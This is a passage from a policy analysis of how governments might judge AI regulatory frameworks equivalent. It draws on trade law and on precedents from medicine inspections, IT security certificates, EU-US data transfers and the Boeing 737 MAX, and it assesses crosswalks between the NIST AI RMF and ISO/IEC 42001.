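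The exporting country first identifies the heating rule as the one it wants to replace and asks what the rule is for. The importing country then explains the purpose. It should also identify the risk, state its level of protection and supply either its risk assessment or a technical justification based on an international standard. These details come from a decision on Article 4 by the SPS Committee, which oversees the treaty. The committee adopted the decision in 2001 and updated it in 2004 (WTO, 2021). In this example, the importing country accepts at most one illness per million litres. Its risk assessment shows that juice meets this level if it contains, on average, no more than one live bacterium per 100 litres.

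In the third step, the importing country specifies an "objective basis of comparison" as precisely as it can. Here it chooses the number of live bacteria left after treatment. Its untreated juice contains up to 1,000 bacteria per litre, and heating kills all but 1 in 100,000 of them, which leaves at most one per 100 litres.

The exporting country's trials show that high pressure kills all but 1 in 10,000 bacteria, so it is ten times weaker than heating. But strict hygiene rules in the country's orchards keep untreated juice below 100 bacteria per litre. Multiplying 100 by 1/10,000 gives 0.01 per litre, the same result as heating. Codex allows a country to rely on several measures in combination, so the orchard rules count. Someone who compared only the two treatments would have rejected juice that is just as safe.

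In the remaining steps, the importing country reviews the evidence, explains any concerns and, if possible, suggests how to resolve them. It might object that all the orchard data came from one dry summer. The exporting country could then provide data from a wet year or raise the pressure. The importing country then announces its judgement, giving reasons if it refuses, and the two sides try to settle any remaining disagreement.

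The SPS Committee added rules against stalling. An importing country should normally respond to an exporting country's request for equivalence within six months, move faster for products it already buys from that country, and not ask again for information it already has. It may not suspend existing imports merely because it has received a request.

The committee also dealt with governments whose own rules fall short of their stated aims. Suppose domestic heated juice actually causes three illnesses per million litres. The importing country should then correct that shortfall separately and recognise the foreign measure if it has the same effect as the domestic one. Otherwise a government could hold foreign producers to a target that domestic producers miss.

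Even for food, countries have found equivalence hard to establish. The 2001 decision acknowledged that countries, especially developing ones, had difficulty applying Article 4, and that there might be cheaper and quicker ways to expand trade. Codex is still reworking its guidance. In September 2024, the responsible committee sent a draft of consolidated equivalence guidelines back to Step 2, an early stage of the Codex procedure, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *CCFICS27 Delegate Report*.

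### The same procedure for hiring software

Suppose one country requires companies to evaluate hiring software for bias and document the results, as in Measure 2.11 of the NIST AI RMF. Another country has no such rule but requires a recruiter to review every application the software rejects. The second country asks the first to accept this review as equivalent.

The first country can explain that its rule is meant to prevent wrongful rejections that fall more heavily on some groups. It then has to state its level of protection, but it has none, because its rule lets each company decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate. The exporting country therefore doesn't know what it has to prove.

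The SPS Committee's other route is to show that a measure has the same effect as the importing country's own rule, but this doesn't help much either. Companies that comply with a process-based rule can differ a hundredfold in risk, like the two firms in the earlier example. If a foreign company only has to be as safe as the riskiest domestic company that complies, nearly any system may qualify. If it has to match the safest, it faces a stricter rule than domestic companies do. Picking a point in between means setting a level of protection, which the rule's drafters avoided doing.

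A defender of the method could reply that food regulators don't always need a number, because Codex allows a country to express its level of protection in words. Codex expects mostly qualitative comparisons for laws and enforcement agencies, quantitative ones for specific requirements such as laboratory tests, and a mixture for control programmes. Most AI risk management frameworks resemble the laws and control programmes. A government could declare, for instance, that every rejected job applicant must have a realistic chance of getting an error corrected, and then judge whether review by a recruiter provides that chance.

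That would be better than comparing the two rules line by line, but the government still has to choose the level itself, and it has to be a level that some systems fail to meet. A rule that each company must keep risk within its own tolerance meets neither condition. The EU AI Act goes only part of the way, because Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

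The procedure would work much better with a limit, such as the two-point maximum gap in error rates used earlier. The exporting country could sample applications and count the wrongful rejections in each group. If the gap after the recruiters' review were 1.5 points, the missing bias evaluation wouldn't matter. The sample would have to include companies that do only what the foreign law requires.

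### Software as a service

The TBT Agreement applies to AI inside a product, such as the system that steers a car, but it excludes services. If the company with the ranking software lets customers abroad use it over the internet, it is probably supplying a service, which the agreement would not cover.

Services fall under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995). Under Article VII, a government that authorises, licenses or certifies service suppliers "may recognize" education, experience, licences or certifications from another country, or requirements met there. It can do so by agreement or on its own initiative. It has no duty to recognise anything, and the article contains no test of whether the foreign requirement achieves the same objective.

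A government that recognises one country's certificates has duties towards other countries. Suppose Canada licensed suppliers of hiring software and accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates issued in Japan. If it did this under an agreement with Japan, it would have to give other interested members, such as Brazil, an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a comparable agreement. If it acted alone, it would have to give Brazil a chance to show that Brazilian certificates deserved the same treatment. Article VII also recommends that, where appropriate, countries base recognition on criteria that many countries have agreed, which would favour an international standard over a national one. But a country that doesn't authorise, license or certify suppliers of hiring software has no decision to make under this article.

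How far a government may favour some countries over others is debatable. Article II of GATS forbids a member to treat services from one country worse than like services from another, but Article VII seems to let a member recognise some countries' standards and not others'. Cantore's *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?* asks how the two fit together. Practice offers limited guidance. *Magnificent Seven* reports few notices of recognition under Article VII in cross-border financial services. It also finds that regulators and academics may not mean the same thing by words such as "equivalence", "recognition" and "deference".

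### Voluntary frameworks

Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement covers only mandatory rules. The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary, which makes them "standards" under the agreement, so Article 2.7 doesn't require any government to consider accepting one in place of the other. The American customer who wanted proof that its supplier meets the AI RMF isn't a government, so it can refuse an ISO certificate for any reason.

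The two documents may not be standards as the treaty defines them. The definition covers rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and for the related processes and production methods. A requirement to test each version of a product before release could fit, but a requirement for top management to adopt an AI policy is much harder to describe as a production method.

A law can also give a voluntary document legal force. It is debatable whether the Texan safe harbour makes NIST's profile for generative AI mandatory in the treaty's sense. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" were a technical regulation, although companies could sell tuna without the label.

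Article 2.4 requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard and serves a purpose named in the treaty, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If ISO/IEC 42001 counts as a relevant standard, governments have a reason to copy it into their AI laws. If several did so, their rules would be similar and they would have less need to judge equivalence.

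The TBT Agreement also covers state laws. Under Article 3, the US federal government must take reasonable measures to ensure that states comply with most of Article 2, including the duty to consider foreign rules. The three states' clauses on frontier AI probably don't conflict with this duty, because a requirement to report incidents or publish a safety framework applies to the developer and doesn't specify what a product must be like. A state law that set a maximum failure rate for AI in cars would be more likely to conflict.

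### Do the existing rules suffice?

*Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and international economic law, argues that the TBT Agreement will become more important as AI spreads through manufacturing. Governments already notify the TBT Committee of draft rules on drones, autonomous vehicles and internet-connected devices, which suggests they think the treaty applies to such products. They do this early enough for other governments to comment before the text is final. Members submitted 3,337 notifications on all subjects in 2019.

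This is good evidence that governments use the treaty for products that contain AI, but weaker evidence about equivalence, because a government can notify a draft rule without considering whether any foreign rule would serve its purpose. Early comments on drafts may still prevent some needless differences between rules. The chapter also acknowledges that smart products blur the line between goods and services, which makes it less clear which treaty applies.

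da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, sees more obstacles. Governments haven't settled on a terminology for AI, they disagree about whether AI fits the TBT framework at all, and they have to regulate a technology that acts autonomously and adapts. Much international AI regulation also consists of abstract, voluntary principles, which makes compliance difficult to determine. Even so, da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the WTO could contribute something that other international bodies can't, because it has binding rules and a procedure for settling disputes.

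Two features of AI systems' behaviour make conformity harder to define, and randomness is probably the easier one to handle. A hiring system may score the same application differently on two days, so a single test proves little. Juice also varies from litre to litre, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission tells importing countries to take variability and uncertainty into account. A regulator can define conformity as a rate, such as at most 5 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, and test a large enough sample.

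Change after approval is a more serious difficulty. When a manufacturer modifies an approved product, Article 5.2.7 of the TBT Agreement limits the new assessment to what is necessary to show that the product still meets the rules. If a heater gets a new plug, that may mean testing only the plug. But when a provider updates the model in a hiring system, which may happen every month, an assessor can't easily tell which behaviour has changed. A full test each time would be expensive, while a partial test could miss an important change. Codex requires the two countries to tell each other promptly about significant changes in their food programmes, but for AI somebody would first have to define what counts as significant.

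### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, EU countries designate organisations called notified bodies to carry out outside assessments. Article 39 allows an assessment body from a non-EU country to do the same work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, on matters such as independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

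The European Commission's *Recital 127*, which explains this arrangement, links it to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. It calls on the Commission to explore international instruments and, in particular, to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. A recital helps readers interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so the Commission has no deadline for concluding such agreements.

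Article 39 is like accepting foreign tests of the heater while keeping the rule about guards. If the EU had an agreement with South Korea, a laboratory there could assess a system for the European market, but the laboratory would apply the EU's requirements. A certificate that the system met South Korean law would not be enough. In Article 39, "equivalent" refers to the laboratory's qualifications, not to the rules for AI systems.

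The company with the ranking software would gain little from such an agreement, because for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. Foreign assessors would matter more for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, for which the Act can require an outside assessment.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

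Using a database of digital trade provisions, da Fonseca Azevedo counted five trade agreements with clauses specifically on AI in 2024. Four were digital economy agreements, a newer type of treaty about online trade, and one was a conventional free trade agreement. The five include the agreement between Australia and Singapore and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand.

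Most of these clauses encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy, safe and ethical AI. The agreement between Britain and Singapore covers the most topics, including technical standards, algorithmic transparency and opportunities for joint testing. Joint testing could help regulators learn whether they can rely on each other's results, which is a condition for accepting them under Article 6 of the TBT Agreement. But agreeing to cooperate on tests does not oblige either country to accept the other's certificates.

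Governments may have gone further since that count. A mutual recognition agreement for AI would need to name the requirements it covers and the bodies that may assess compliance, and oblige each side to accept the results. If a later agreement lacks that obligation, a company that has passed an assessment in one country may still have to repeat it in the other.

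## What happened when regulators relied on one another's checks?

Regulators of medicines, IT products, personal data and aircraft have relied on other countries' checks for decades, with mixed results. The EU and the US agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but took almost twenty years to make the agreement work. European judges annulled two arrangements for sending personal data to the US. European aviation officials accepted much of the American certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX, then spent more than 20 months re-examining the aircraft after two crashes. These cases suggest what governments would need before they could safely accept one another's AI assessments.

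### Medicine factories

Inspectors check whether medicine factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on matters such as hygiene, equipment and records. If the EU and the US both inspect a factory in Ohio, they do the same job twice. In 1998 they signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex meant to prevent this. They never fully implemented the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

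The next serious attempt began in May 2014, when EU and US officials started to audit each other's supervisory systems, according to EMA's *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition of inspections of medicines* (2017). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent observers to an existing EU programme in which two countries audit the inspectorate of a third. They first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate. RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that they had observed 13 more audits by March 2017.

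In 2017 the two sides amended the annex and set deadlines. The EU had until 1 July to assess the FDA, and the FDA had until 1 November to assess at least eight EU countries, according to the law firm Jones Day (2017). The trade journal PharmTech noted that the work was uneven, since the EU had to assess one agency while the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries. The FDA's deadline for the rest was 15 July 2019.

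Both sides kept to the timetable. In June 2017 the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections at a level equivalent to the EU's. On 1 November the FDA confirmed its first eight EU countries, including the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) lists all eight. The FDA confirmed 12 more in 2018 and the last eight in 2019, finishing with Slovakia four days before the deadline.

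The regulators compared only whether each inspectorate had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect factories properly, so they didn't have to compare whole legal systems or test every medicine. Because the FDA decided country by country, an inspectorate that wasn't ready delayed only its own recognition. But EU importers couldn't stop retesting American-made human medicines until the FDA had recognised the whole group, which happened when it confirmed Slovakia on 11 July 2019. Each batch still needs a certificate from its manufacturer.

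Recognition has spread slowly to other products. Veterinary medicines needed separate assessments, which began to take effect in May 2023 and ended in May 2026. Human vaccines are still outside the agreement's working scope. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to decide case by case whether to rely on FDA inspections in third countries. A joint committee keeps the list of recognised authorities and discusses disagreements. Each side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it sees an exceptional need.

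EMA gives no figures on defective medicines before and after 2017. Its guide is therefore good evidence that the agreement works administratively and that regulators trust it, but not that patients are just as safe as they were with two inspections.

### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests a defined configuration of a product against a list of security requirements. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how rigorous the evaluation was. According to a post on the government IT site GovLoop, sellers advertise a product's EAL without explaining which properties the laboratory tested.

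Suppose two firewalls both have EAL 4 certificates. One laboratory checked whether its firewall blocks forged network traffic, while the other checked only whether administrators have to log in. The evaluations could be equally rigorous, but a buyer would learn very little from the ratings about which firewall was safer.

Member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept certificates issued by other members. The testing laboratory atsec dates the arrangement to 1998, with revisions in 2000, 2006 and 2014. The 2000 version covered certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4. The current version, ratified on 8 September 2014, is narrower, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by Germany's IT security agency, BSI. It covers evaluations that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, a shared list of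 requirements for one type of product. Without such a profile, members recognise an evaluation only up to EAL 2, plus a check on how the manufacturer fixes flaws.

The members wanted evaluations in different countries to give comparable and reproducible results at a reasonable cost. A shared profile helps because it specifies what every laboratory must test, and often how. In late 2025, for example, Common Criteria's *News and Events* invited comments on changes to individual test activities in the profiles for drive encryption. If the two laboratories in the example had used the same firewall profile, both would have had to test for forged traffic.

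The lower ceiling makes sense for a similar reason. At higher levels, evaluators study a product's design more deeply and try harder to break in, so the result depends more on their skill. An importing country can check fairly easily that a foreign laboratory has run a standard test, but it is harder to check that the laboratory's staff were as skilled as its own evaluators. The lower ceiling also means that manufacturers of products that need thorough testing benefit less from recognition and may have to pay for another evaluation abroad.

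The members took 16 years to arrive at this version. The arrangement has continued to grow under the narrower terms, and Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but doesn't issue them.

### Personal data

EU law restricts sending personal data outside the Union. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by deciding that it protects data adequately. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The comparison covers a large part of the other country's legal system, including the powers of its intelligence agencies.

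The Commission accepted the first American arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2000. The Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2015, in *Schrems I*, and the decision on its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, in *Schrems II*. Max Schrems, an Austrian activist, brought both challenges. The court objected mainly to US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article by his campaign group, noyb. Companies had promised to protect the data, but their promises didn't bind intelligence agencies, so the gap would have remained even if every company had complied fully.

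The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. By then the US had created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints about surveillance. A French member of parliament, Philippe Latombe, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, and the court refused on 3 September 2025. King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) explains that the court ruled on whether US protection was adequate when the Commission adopted the decision.

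According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the General Court's judgment confirms that essential equivalence doesn't require identical protection. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the court applied this to data security as well. But an article in Lawfare suggests that the ruling may owe more to Latombe's weak arguments than to the strength of the framework. The court also noted that if American law changes, the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal its decision, or limit its scope (quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*).

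American law changed within ten months. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's decision had mentioned that the president could remove FTC members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A month later, the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to assess the consequences. She wrote that independent supervision is one of the key elements of an adequacy assessment (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

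noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and wants the Commission to withdraw it. Officials on both sides disagree. At a conference in November, the American official in charge of the framework argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that complaints pass through several other stages before they reach it. A Commission official was also confident, but described the matter as under "ongoing assessment" (Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Propp and Swire, writing with a colleague, argue that the ruling doesn't undo the separate procedure for complaints about surveillance.

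The officials are right that the ruling left the FTC's powers intact. But a commissioner whom the president can dismiss at will may hesitate to pursue a company the president favours, which was the reason for requiring independence. The Court of Justice may settle the matter. In mid-November 2026, Latombe's appeal was still undecided and Schrems was preparing his own challenge. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework at that time.

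### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under an agreement signed in 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the certification of American airliners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates the result. They swap roles for European aircraft. The ultimate aim was for the validating agency to accept the other's work without further review, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. In 2016 the agencies adopted a plan to reduce the validating agency's involvement.

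Boeing applied to both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, for approval of the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. EASA concentrated on the main new features it knew of, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers, and on differences between European and American rules. But EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that a flight-control function called MCAS was new or critical.

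MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had rated an unintended activation a "major" failure instead of a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed the company to analyse MCAS less rigorously. Wrong sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

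American evidence supports EASA's account, though EASA had an interest in blaming others for what it had missed. The US Department of Justice alleged that Boeing employees had lied to the FAA about the same system, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to settle for about $2.5 billion. A court acquitted the one employee whose prosecution GAO mentions. If the allegation is right, the FAA lacked important information, and EASA, which relied on the FAA's checks, lacked it as well.

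Suppose the American and European aviation agencies, each working alone, would miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if the European agency examines only what the American one has pointed out, both will miss it about one time in ten, even though two agencies have approved the aircraft. Agencies that use similar methods can also make the same mistakes. *Certification Issues Revealed by the 737 Max Crisis*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, argues that the EU should learn from the American failures too, because several countries and regions had used the US process as a model.

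After the first crash, EASA still followed the FAA, adopting its emergency instructions to pilots the day they were issued. After the second, EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then spent more than 20 months on its own review of the flight controls. EASA found wiring that didn't meet separation rules and could have caused another dangerous failure. Some of its simulator tests gave different results from those in Boeing's documents. It also concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods extended beyond MCAS.

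EASA allowed the aircraft to return in January 2021, with new software, wiring changes and pilot training. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would make its own safety assessments (AIN (2021)). The National reported that the same policy applied to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. The agencies didn't need a new treaty for this because, as Ky explained in an interview (Aviation Week, *Ky*), the existing agreements were worded generally enough to let each side secure the level of safety it wanted.

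EASA followed up its promise by requiring Boeing to develop a more reliable way of measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, starting with the 737 MAX 10. That model has an improved measuring system, which Boeing will make standard across the MAX family (Lapers, 2026, *updt • La FAA certifie le Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, but European approval didn't follow automatically. Boeing was still hoping to get it within "months" (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*).

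GAO found the FAA's and EASA's activities and standards largely similar, though their reviews differ in depth. The FAA doesn't usually re-examine the technical basis for a manufacturer's findings in its final review, whereas EASA's engineers do so for selected risks. GAO got its information about Europe mostly from EASA itself. It also acknowledged that it could not tell whether the two processes differ appreciably in safety outcomes, because it had studied policies, procedures and law. A crosswalk between two AI frameworks is unlikely to show whether their safety outcomes differ, given that auditors could not determine this from a detailed comparison of two mature aviation systems.

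### Conditions for relying on someone else's check

Recognition was most stable where regulators had specified what they were comparing. The medicines agreement concerns inspectorates, and the Common Criteria now favour tests against a shared profile. The data arrangements, by contrast, depend on so much of American law that a ruling about the president's power to dismiss officials can put them in doubt. But a specific comparison can still miss a danger, as when EASA had a definite list of features to examine that didn't properly include the dangerous one. A regulator that relies on another's work therefore needs a way to look for omissions, such as spot-checking matters that nobody has flagged.

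Regulators also need to see how their counterparts work. The FDA watched European regulators audit one another before it relied on their inspections, which gave it evidence about practice as well as rules. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, experts from member countries similarly follow evaluations in a country that wants to issue certificates. In aviation, the agencies had declared their systems sufficiently compatible and had years of contact with each other, which probably made EASA more willing to examine only the issues others pointed out.

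Finally, regulators have to be able to suspend recognition easily when something changes. EASA could ground an aircraft within two days of a crash, and medicine regulators can send their own inspectors. Suspension has been much slower in data protection. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years before a court annulled it, and an annulment can't bring back data that companies have already sent. The European Commission can act faster than a court, but it has to judge its own earlier decision, and thousands of organisations depend on the result.

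### The cost of refusing recognition

Refusing to recognise another regulator's inspections can make medicines less safe as well as more expensive. When European inspectors repeat a competent FDA inspection, they have less time to visit riskier factories elsewhere. According to EMA, about 40% of finished medicines sold in the EU come from overseas, and 80% of the manufacturers of their active ingredients are outside the EU.

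Aviation regulators face the same limit. Ky admitted in 2019 that EASA, with a staff of 800, could not examine every manufacturer's software analyses in detail, but he insisted that it had to see and validate everything critical to safety (AIN (2019)). Closer scrutiny since the crashes has contributed to longer and less certain approval times, according to the publisher Informa Markets, although Boeing's many other problems make it hard to say by how much. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA again sought to save time, announcing plans to streamline approvals of advanced aircraft, with regular reviews by their leaders (Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

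Without the data framework, companies would have to use special contract clauses, which the think tank CEPA describes as cumbersome, expensive and open to further lawsuits. A large cloud provider can afford the lawyers more easily than a small firm.

Recognition also takes work, because somebody must assess the foreign authority and keep checking it. The FDA's 28 assessments were probably worthwhile, since they can prevent repeated inspections for many years. The same effort would make little sense for a product that few companies export. The harm a mistake could cause also matters. A country might reasonably accept foreign checks on software that recommends films but run its own tests on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

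### How AI frameworks compare

None of the four AI arrangements below clearly meets all three conditions.

| Arrangement | Specified object of comparison | Observation of the other side's checks | Review and power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | No, users choose among the subcategories | No official inspectors to observe | No recognition to withdraw |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Partly, because each company sets its own boundaries and risk criteria | Partly, through accreditation | Yes, the certification body can withdraw the certificate |
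| California's clause on federal incident reporting | Yes, the reporting standards | Not required | Yes, the state must revoke its regulation if the federal document no longer qualifies |
| Foreign assessors under Article 39 of the EU AI Act | Yes, the assessors' competence and independence | Depends on a future agreement | Depends on a future agreement |

California's clause comes close because it covers so little, but the state doesn't have to check what the federal agency does with the reports, so an agency could qualify even if it collected them on time and never read them.

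Article 39 most resembles the medicines agreement, since both depend on whether a foreign body is competent to do a defined job. If the EU negotiated such an agreement with South Korea, its officials could watch Korean assessors at work before accepting their results, as the FDA did in Sweden. The two sides would also need to agree on what the assessors should test. Because the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, two competent assessors could still apply different limits.

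An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has much the same weakness as an EAL number without a shared profile, because two certified sellers of hiring software may have tested for different kinds of error. A profile for hiring software could name the errors to measure, the groups to compare and the test data to use. Governments could then recognise results for that type of product without deciding whether two entire frameworks are equivalent.

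The 737 MAX is the closest warning for frontier models, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. A regulator that reads only a developer's safety framework and reports may never learn of a dangerous capability that the developer has overlooked or rated as minor. If a second country's regulator accepts the first one's conclusion, it adds no new information. At least one of the two regulators would need access to the model and staff who can test it for problems the developer hasn't mentioned.

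## What can a crosswalk show?

A crosswalk shows which provisions of two frameworks cover the same subject. If it also records how the provisions in each pair relate, a reader can work out whether meeting one means meeting the other. Most of the crosswalks on NIST's site don't record these relationships. The company with the ranking software could therefore send its American customer a crosswalk with no gaps and still fail to meet many of the provisions in it.

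### How to make one

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe a NIST method for comparing documents. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects.

The mapper (the person who makes the comparison) first writes down who will use it, what they want to learn, which kinds of provision it pairs, its direction and how exhaustive it will be. For the ranking software, the purpose might be to tell customers which AI RMF subcategories every company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meets. That purpose requires a strict comparison, but much looser pairs would be enough to point engineers to further reading. If the mapper states no purpose, users have to guess what each pair means.

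The mapper then chooses a relationship style, which determines what to record about each pair.

| Style | What the mapper records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | That two provisions are related | Govern 2.2 (training) is related to ISO clause 7.2 (competence) |
| Supportive mapping | How one provision helps to achieve another | Training is one way to achieve competence |
| Set theory mapping | How far two provisions overlap | Each provision contains something that the other lacks |
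| Structural mapping | Which provisions belong under which heading | Govern 1.3 is part of Govern 1 |

In a supportive mapping, the mapper can also record whether the supporting provision is one option among several, a necessary part of the other provision, or something that must come before it. A concept crosswalk is the quickest style to make and gives the least information. Anyone can turn the other styles into a concept crosswalk by deleting the extra details, but turning a concept crosswalk into another style means judging every pair again.

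Next, the mapper judges a representative sample of pairs and asks other experts to review the sample and the stated purpose. They may find that the purpose is too vague, that the style doesn't suit it, or that one person's views have influenced the verdicts too much. The mapper then judges the remaining pairs and notes the reason for each verdict.

### Wording, meaning and results

Set theory mapping is the most useful style for judging equivalence. The mapper decides whether the first provision is equal to the second, is a subset of it, is a superset of it, intersects with it, or has no relationship with it. The mapper must also state whether that judgment is based on the provisions' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), or the results of carrying them out (functional).

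Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two older NIST frameworks. PR.AC-1 in the cybersecurity framework and PR.AC-P1 in the privacy framework both require an organisation to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials. PR.AC-1 covers authorised devices, users and processes, while PR.AC-P1 lists individuals instead of users.

PR.AC-1 and PR.AC-P1 intersect syntactically, because PR.AC-1 contains the word "users" and PR.AC-P1 contains "individuals". They are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents, and NIST's own mapping records them as equal on semantic grounds. If "individuals" also included people who never use the system, PR.AC-1 would be a subset of PR.AC-P1. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret unless the crosswalk states the grounds for it.

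The word "superset" can also be confusing because it describes what a provision contains, not who complies with it. Suppose provision A requires tests for bias and security, while provision B requires only tests for bias. A is a superset of B, but fewer companies comply with A. Compliance with A is enough for B only if the verdict on A is "equal" or "superset".

Functional grounds come closest to what regulators need, since they concern results. But a process-based requirement often results in a document. A company that follows Map 1.5 of the AI RMF produces a written risk tolerance, and one that follows the matching ISO clause produces written risk criteria. A mapper could reasonably call the two provisions functionally equal, even if the companies accept very different risks.

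### The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

Microsoft based its crosswalk between these two documents on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO normally allows only editorial corrections after that stage, so the published standard should differ little, but a careful user would still check the clause numbers.

Microsoft found at least one ISO provision for each of the 72 subcategories. It recorded no relationship types, so the reader has to judge each row. The table below classifies six rows by meaning. Entries that begin with B come from Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A.

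| AI RMF subcategory | Matching ISO provisions | ISO provisions compared with the subcategory | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for AI risk decisions | Clauses 5.1, 5.2 and 9.3, on leadership, policy and management review | Probably superset | Top managers must also adopt an AI policy and review the management system |
| Map 1.5: risk tolerance is determined and documented | Clause 6.1.1, on planning for risks | Equal | Each company sets its own limit in both cases |
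| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive risk management training | Clause 7.2, on competence | Intersects | A company can hire people who already have the skills |
| Measure 2.11: fairness and bias are evaluated | B.5.4 and B.5.5, on impacts on people and society | Intersects | A company can describe possible unfairness without testing the system for it |
| Measure 3.3: people can report problems and appeal outcomes | B.8.2 to B.8.4, on user information, external reporting and incidents | Intersects | Reporting a problem is not the same as appealing a decision |
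| Govern 1.7: systems are retired safely | B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring | Intersects at most | Monitoring a running system doesn't ensure that it is retired safely |

Other readers could disagree with some of these verdicts. For example, NIST doesn't specify how to evaluate bias under Measure 2.11, so a lenient mapper might accept a thorough impact assessment and call the row equal, while a strict one would want test results.

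A few rows are puzzling. For Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, Microsoft lists seven ISO entries, including those on staff roles and on data, but omits the one on verifying and validating the system. It lists the ISO entry "Communication of incidents" beside Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets, instead of Manage 4.3, on communicating incidents. Govern 5.2 appears twice, with different matches.

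These look like slips that a reviewer would probably have caught. NIST checks that a submitted crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, but its published conditions don't require the crosswalk to reflect the other document accurately. A company that relies on Microsoft's table therefore has to check the ISO side itself.

### Other crosswalks on NIST's site

NIST also lists comparisons of the AI RMF with other international standards and with frameworks from Singapore and Japan. The comparisons vary considerably in how detailed they are.

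| Document compared with the AI RMF | Date of crosswalk | Unit of comparison | Relationship within each pair | Gaps or differences noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Undated | 72 subcategories | Not recorded | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management guidance | 2025 | 4 functions | Not recorded | One ISO clause |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | 2025 | 19 categories | Not recorded | 8 AI RMF categories |
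| AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | 2023 | 19 categories | Not recorded | None |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | 2024 | 39 topics | Described in words | Differences on 6 topics |

The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894 has only four rows, one for each function of the AI RMF. The Govern row sets all 19 Govern subcategories beside ten ISO headings, so a reader can't easily tell from it whether the ISO guidance covers staff training. NIST's page lists only one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. Even that gap is debatable, because Govern 5 of the AI RMF concerns engagement with people outside the development team.

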